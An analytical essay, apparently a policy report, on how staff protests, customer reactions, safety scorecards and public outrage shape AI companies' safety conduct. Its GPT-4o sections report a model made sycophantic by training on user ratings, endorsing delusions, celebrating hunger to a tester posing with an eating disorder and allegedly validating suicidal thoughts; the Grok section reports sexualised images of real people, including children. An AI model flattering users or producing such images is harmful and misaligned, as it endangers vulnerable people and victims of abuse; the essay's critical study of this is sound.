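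Current and former employees gave Nolan a different explanation: layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers everywhere, and companies hope to replace some of them with AI. This fits most of Google better than it fits DeepMind, which has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). DeepMind's researchers are still scarce, but there is no sign that enough of them were willing to leave together before the contract was signed. At the time, Google's managers had more to fear from the Pentagon than from these researchers.

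Several people resigned afterwards. Turner left on 9 June, and *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that month that a Google director had resigned over the company's military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. In a farewell letter quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human". Resignations spread over months are easier for a company to absorb than a joint threat made while it is still negotiating. These resignations also removed some of the most determined critics from Google, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict.

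### The union at Google DeepMind

Other DeepMind staff in London decided to stay and form a union. A DeepMind employee wrote in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* that much of the interest in organising began when Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to negotiate with management on behalf of staff. The union reported that 98% were in favour, but only its own members voted, out of a workforce of more than 1,000.

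The union wants Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse would probably be the easiest demand for Google to grant, though a few refusals would not necessarily stop a project. Ending all use by the US military would be far harder and would risk the treatment that Anthropic received.

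On 19 May management declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. Under British rules this opened a period of 20 working days for negotiation, which the two sides could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise it. Google's offer to talk was therefore partly a response to a formal rule, as was its decision in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, linked that decision to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces.

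As of 1 December, about 1,200 London staff were waiting to vote on recognition. Their campaign may already have led DeepMind to reconsider a clause in its employment contract that barred researchers from ever criticising the company, even after leaving. Liguori had published the contract, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking at amending the clause, including for people who have already signed it. The timing fits this explanation, but managers have not yet made the change. It would be a smaller gain than recognition and would require little of Google, but it would make it easier for outsiders to learn of problems.

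Winning the vote would not give the union a say over military contracts. Management says staff can bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, and British law requires an employer to negotiate only on those subjects when it is forced to recognise a union. The union would need Google's agreement to get anything more, and its strongest way to win that would be a strike by staff Google cannot easily replace. Liguori, who helped with the union drive before resigning, thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, but she told Steinhorn she was not saying one was close.

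## Two cases in which staff and users pushed against caution

Years before the DeepMind union drive, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a joint threat to leave can be. In November 2023 nearly all of them said they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and most of the board was gone within days. The staff wanted the return of the chief executive, Sam Altman, not more caution. The board had dismissed him because it did not trust what he told it. In August 2025 OpenAI's customers won an equally fast reversal when they protested against the removal of GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering people.

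### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. Most directors were independent and held no shares, so that they could put the mission first even if investors objected.

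On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, and he quit the company.

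Altman spent the weekend negotiating to come back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

On Monday staff replied with a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced. They wrote that they might join Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent ones. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. In a later court case he testified that he had signed to keep the company from being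 destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, four days after the dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Staff got nearly everything they had asked for, although Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Why staff signed

Many employees stood to lose a lot of money. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Shontell had also heard that one of the venture capital firms helped to draft the staff letter, which would make it less spontaneous than it looked.

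OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted solely for money. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* (2025) quotes a former employee who signed the letter and called this denial "a blatant lie", because people had millions of dollars at stake and kept asking each other what would happen to the share sale. But the same person said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman and signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

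Toner gave another explanation in a 2024 interview, published in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him when he might soon be back in charge. OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose their shares for criticising the company, probably also discouraged dissent. If Toner is right, some of the 747 people who signed in support of Altman did so partly because they feared him.

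At least one person signed the letter for the sake of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the long-term risks of AI at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms. The letter opposed the board's attempt to control Altman, but it is not evidence that 97% of OpenAI's staff opposed caution.

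### Whether safety was at issue

Shear wrote when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion for OpenAI's new board after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, which followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner and McCauley objected that staff, the press and the public could not see the full report.

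The directors' accounts make the dispute look narrower. Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the GPT-4 Turbo model to skip review by an internal safety board. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

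Some caution is needed with this testimony because it comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the trial did not settle who was right.

The two accounts are compatible, because safety was indirectly at issue. A board can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe its chief executive, even when it doesn't object to any particular decision. In terms of the cost model, the directors thought they had too small a chance of detecting a failing.

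Staff had little chance to see it that way, because the directors wouldn't explain themselves. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Staff also wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity with OpenAI's purpose could defend that position, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

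### Why the threat worked

This was the most effective employee action the AI industry has seen. OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board that legally controlled their company, whereas the petition against Project Maven ended one small contract.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering all of them jobs. An employee who resigns in protest normally takes a personal risk without knowing whether others will follow. Here, each person became safer as more people signed, because a team that moved together would keep its projects and leaders. Rivals were also recruiting, and the head of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. If most staff had left, the directors would have controlled an organisation with almost no employees.

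Staff may not have meant to carry out their plan to join Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the plan "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and others did not want to work in such a large bureaucracy. But the directors could not safely test this, because they would lose the company if they were wrong.

The campaign had other advantages that safety campaigns rarely have. Senior managers signed the letter, so employees who joined in did not risk punishment from them. The demand was simple, and the directors could meet it in a day by resigning. They owned no shares, so they had no share income to lose. Maven's opponents, by contrast, asked managers to give up business the managers wanted.

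The main rival explanation is pressure from investors. Several were trying to bring Altman back, and some explored legal action against the board. Customers were also approaching Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, in case OpenAI collapsed. These pressures surely helped, but investors could not remove the directors. The board had been set up to resist investors, and it was still holding out on Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Without the staff's threat, the directors could probably have waited for the investors to calm down.

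Altman still runs OpenAI, and the episode showed that a board created to put the mission ahead of profit could not dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell told the court she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. OpenAI broke up both of its teams for long-term AI safety in 2024. This is hard to attribute to the staff letter, since Campbell also described a gradual shift towards commercial products over several years. The new board added some safeguards, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and it now has a safety committee.

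### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o became the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT in May 2024. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people even when they were wrong or in danger. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users posted examples of the model endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger.

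The fault came partly from training the model to give answers that users liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the added signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

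OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when users liked the model. Critics got what they wanted within days, but OpenAI gave up little by returning to a version that was still in use the previous week. Keeping the promise to block popular releases would require a larger sacrifice.

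### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, which used questions designed to provoke flattery, the new model gave sycophantic answers less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Many users hated the change. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying customers got it back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that some had become attached to it.

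Not all of the users who protested wanted flattery. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Withdrawing a tool without notice would annoy people even if the replacement were better in every way. Still, the protest kept in use a model that OpenAI knew was more prone to flattery.

Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, filed the first lawsuit over GPT-4o and suicide. They alleged that the model had validated his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed its release. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. In November, seven more suits followed in California, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had ignored internal warnings about the model's sycophancy.

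In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A similar share seemed unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Clinicians working with OpenAI judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. These figures are not independent evidence, because OpenAI chose the conversations and the standard, but the company had no obvious reason to make GPT-4o look worse while it was still selling it.

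These percentages also help explain why a user trial can miss a serious danger. If 10,000 people try an update, about 15 might be showing signs of suicidal planning that week. Even if the update is terrible for all 15, their ratings will barely change the average.

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began moving some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a more cautious model. Some subscribers objected to the switch as well, complaining that they had paid for one model and were getting another. Some of OpenAI's most committed customers were thus opposing the caution that legal pressure encouraged.

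OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or about 800,000 people according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*. Most people use ChatGPT for free and could not select the model, so its share among those who could was higher. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI did not give in, though it kept the model available to software developers.

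OpenAI said it could retire GPT-4o because newer models had improved and few people still used it. The lawsuits had also made GPT-4o more expensive to keep, a reason OpenAI did not mention. But customers did get some of what they wanted. OpenAI said their feedback had shaped its next models, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, and it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

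### What customers reward

The GPT-4o episode supports a general argument against relying on customers to make AI safer. People judge a chatbot by what they experience, such as its warmth and how often it refuses requests, rather than by safety tests they never see. A refusal that prevents an attack benefits strangers, but the person who made the request sees only an unhelpful answer. A company that follows its customers' preferences will therefore tend to invest in warmth and cut back on refusals. Removing refusals that protect nobody is an improvement, but customers have little reason to care whether the refusals being removed protect anyone.

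This can make safety measures much more expensive. In the invented example from the cost model, a $60 million measure was worth adopting once the chance of detection passed 0.24. Suppose the measure also makes the chatbot refuse more often, and 300,000 frustrated subscribers worth $200 each leave. The cost rises to $120 million, and the measure is worth adopting only if the chance of detection exceeds 0.48.

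The complaints of April 2025 are the best evidence that customers sometimes prefer the safer product. Users noticed that a model had become dangerous to vulnerable people, said so in public and got a safer version within days. The episode also shows that users' opinions depend on how a company collects them. The update did well on thumbs-up ratings and in a small trial, but did badly once people compared examples and discussed what the answers might do to someone in crisis. People who complain in public can consider the effect on others, which a quick rating of whether an answer was pleasant doesn't capture.

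However, the April problem was unusually easy for customers to notice and object to. Anyone could see the flattery and post a screenshot of it, and the danger was to users themselves. It was also irritating, so many people had a selfish reason to complain. AI experts and former executives joined in, which probably made the complaints harder to dismiss. None of this would apply to a safety test that OpenAI had quietly weakened.

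The August protest also fits badly with Hirschman's prediction that people quietly leave when a product gets duller and speak up when it becomes unsafe. Many users found GPT-5 duller and complained loudly. Hirschman had food and cars in mind, which people rarely think of as friends. Emotional attachment seems to make customers more willing to protest to keep a product, including one that may be bad for some of them.

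## Publishing scores of how well companies keep their safety promises

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, but they can't see how a company tests its models or protects them from theft. Researchers and campaign groups have tried to fill this gap by scoring each company publicly. In the cost model, these scores are meant to raise d, the chance of detection. They are good at exposing missing documents, which anyone can look for, but much worse at exposing what companies do in private.

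### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done to keep these commitments.

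The commitments are vague, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions, on whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got the point for empowering its teams if its documents identified a safety team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 decisions (30 questions for 16 companies) and agreed on 76% of them. The whole group discussed the rest. The researchers counted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis.

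The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only five had published safety evaluations.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. They include Palantir among the 11 in their text but give it full marks in one of their tables, and full marks would raise the average to 23%.

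A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that a company protected its weights, not that it left them unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish this evidence. Still, at least one company had satisfied each of the three questions on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

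High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them, partly because half of the companies had no models that generate images or audio and got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. OpenAI came first in a study of documents up to the end of 2024, the year it disbanded both of its long-term AI safety teams.

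The study also can't show whether signing changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader and more regular scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also uses press reports, outside safety tests and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven experts read the evidence and grade the areas they know about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts their grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and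 an F is worth 0. It averages the grades within each area and then averages the six areas.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
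| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Since all six areas count equally, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps to make up for its D+ there. Readers who worry mainly about losing control of AI should look at that column rather than the overall grade. (The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, though its text says C+.)

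The institute is not a neutral judge. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

The top scores have hardly moved. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave the three leaders 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary, and made any pause depend partly on its competitors. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01. Improvements elsewhere may have offset this, but a company can evidently drop an important promise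 and stay in first place.

The grades get press coverage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened promises in its headline, so the report may have hurt Anthropic more than its grade did. It is harder to show that any company improved because of its grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but it also had new people running its AI work, and several companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A company can also respond by giving the scorers less information. xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh, failed to return the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition.

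### The Seoul commitments and xAI's framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary pledges, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The main pledge was to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris. This pledge is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a framework exists.

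Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the companies it graded, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. But it found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive AI.

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, keeps a simpler tracker called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six as having published nothing.

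Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, more than two years after signing. Here d is 1, because several groups have publicized the broken promise, but the publicity has not led either company to keep it. A company can openly break a promise and suffer almost no harm if few customers leave, staff stay and no regulator acts. Mistral is also unlikely to act out of conviction, since its chief executive has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics".

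xAI did eventually respond. It had only a draft framework when the deadline arrived, and said it would revise this within three months. It missed that date as well, and the finished version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. Critics had asked for a document and got one, but it left out much of what would make a framework useful. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some useful analysis of threats in it, but no clear decision-maker and no procedure for what happens to a release if a model crosses a danger threshold.

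Criticism may not explain the timing either. European Union obligations for companies that make general-purpose AI models took effect that same month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 9 April Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for all major new models. A week later Google published an eight-page card with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which found that the model's abilities had improved significantly, but not yet dangerously, in areas including hacking. Google had called the release experimental and planned to publish a card later, so the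 criticism may only have led it to publish sooner.

The longer document said that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, wanted to know who they were and whether any government had been involved. Signatories in Seoul had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help to assess their models. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* therefore accused Google of explicitly breaking that commitment, and of breaking the spirit of another by publishing its report so late. It was fair to call the delay a breach only in spirit, since the Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models.

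*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August 2025 that sixty British lawmakers had signed PauseAI's open letter. A Google DeepMind spokesperson then named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said the company had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the institute received the model only after its public release.

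After five months of pressure, Google had published a fuller report, named three testers and admitted that the British government had not tested the model before the public could use it. These concessions required very little of Google and came too late to affect the most important decision, whether the model was safe enough to release. Google published further technical reports between April and June without naming its testers, so there was no sign by then that naming them had become its practice.

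### The campaign for whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them from retaliation. Because staff see much that outsiders don't, good policies could raise the chance of detecting wrongdoing more than any scorecard could. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI asked for the complete documents, including who is protected, how investigations work and what staff may report to outsiders. More than 35 people and groups signed up, including former AI company employees.

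OpenAI was the only major AI company that had already published its whistleblowing policy, which it did in October 2024 after a scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025. Its policy lets staff report anonymously and commits the company to checking whether the reporting system works, but it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published.

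AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be too generous, because California had just passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, which Anthropic had supported and which was due to take effect within weeks. But the law did not force Anthropic to publish the whole policy, and the campaign had been asking for it since the summer. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, that it planned to share more, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), so it had probably decided by November at the latest. Anthropic later did roughly what the campaign had asked for, but nobody outside the company can say how much the campaign contributed.

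On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy, which prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report concerns to government agencies. The Information presented this as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic and said it could put pressure on other companies. But in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine companies in the Index with a published policy, although Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details.

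In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, but he would not name the company. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

AIWI rates companies only on transparency, and warns that a published whistleblowing policy may still be ineffective. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave credit for anonymous reporting channels, but even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check the quality of their reporting systems. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not consistently followed their policies.

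### Protests and hunger strikes

In June 2025 PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office over the Gemini report. That September Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, wanting Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to stop too. All three ended their fasts without getting what they asked for.

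Hassabis later came close to making the statement the hunger strikers had demanded. In early 2026 he said that he would support a pause if others joined, and by June Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. These statements resemble the strikers' earlier demand, but that is weak evidence that they were a concession. In the intervening months, AI had advanced enough to alarm governments and the companies themselves. The statements also committed the companies to little. Each would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none of the three companies offered to go first. All three had meanwhile weakened earlier written promises to pause on their own.

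In the cost model, small street protests pose little threat to a company because the protesters are rarely important customers and managers can ignore them. A hunger strike can attract reporters and perhaps trouble some employees, but it will usually end within weeks if the company waits.

### Paperwork and conduct

Google, xAI and Anthropic all responded to their critics with documents, but none is known to have delayed a release or run a better test as a result. This supports the objection that scoring rewards paperwork, and that companies will learn to write good policies rather than follow them. Scoring companies on kept promises could also encourage them to promise less. A company that never said it would pause doesn't break a promise by continuing, and Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had signed no commitments.

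Defenders of scoring can reply that critics need written promises to cite. Fortune could say what Google had promised the White House, and PauseAI could cite a numbered commitment from Seoul. Outsiders can compare companies' old and new frameworks, which is how they know that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their promises to pause. Published promises may also matter in court. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a false claim about safety testing can create legal risk. Some recent state laws also require large developers to publish frameworks.

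The reply is convincing for precise promises but much weaker for vague ones, and the threat of being held to a promise gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. The Index's reviewers have complained over several editions that frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. A critic or a judge could check whether a company had kept a promise like "We will not release a model that scores above 40% on this test", but not one like "We will consider appropriate safeguards". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

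Even with better wording, outsiders would still rely on what companies choose to publish. Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades had faults, but they were based on inspections of the kitchens. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing by external evaluators, but the Index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, which may make the testers less willing to criticise them. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

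## Public outrage over Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

The public rarely sees the failings that scorecards cover, but in January 2026 it saw one on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the pictures publicly. xAI, which also owned X, restricted Grok twice within a week. By then some governments had blocked Grok and others were threatening fines. Downloads were rising, however, large advertisers were staying, and no employees were known to be protesting in public. The legal threats probably influenced xAI most, but public anger helped bring them about.

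### How many images Grok made

xAI had added its image-editing tools to X in December, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of someone else. Requests soared after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Some of the people whose photographs users altered were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The newspaper based this count on data from an analytics company. Reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to identify which were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded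 that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million that Grok made. The group's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

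Both counts include pictures of people in swimwear, and neither measures how many of those people had objected. Some users, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves, so the number of victims is unknown, but it was clearly very large. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of another 20,000 images.

### Who acted when

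The French government was among the first to object, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, published the dates of its actions. Most of the remaining timeline comes from Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids* and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

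| Date in 2026 | Pressure | Response by X, xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France calls the images "clearly illegal" | Musk reposts a joke about Grok and bikinis |
| 3 January | Public criticism grows | Musk and X threaten action against users who make illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8–9 January | Ofcom's deadline arrives | X lets only paying users create images through Grok's public account; X and xAI reply to Ofcom |
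| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | |
| By 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X stops Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and promises wider blocks where such images are illegal |
| 16 January | California orders X and xAI to stop making explicit images of people without their consent | |
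| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation of X | |

The first restriction came about a week after France objected and within a day of Ofcom's deadline. It did not satisfy regulators, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, and other critics accused X of charging money for abuse.

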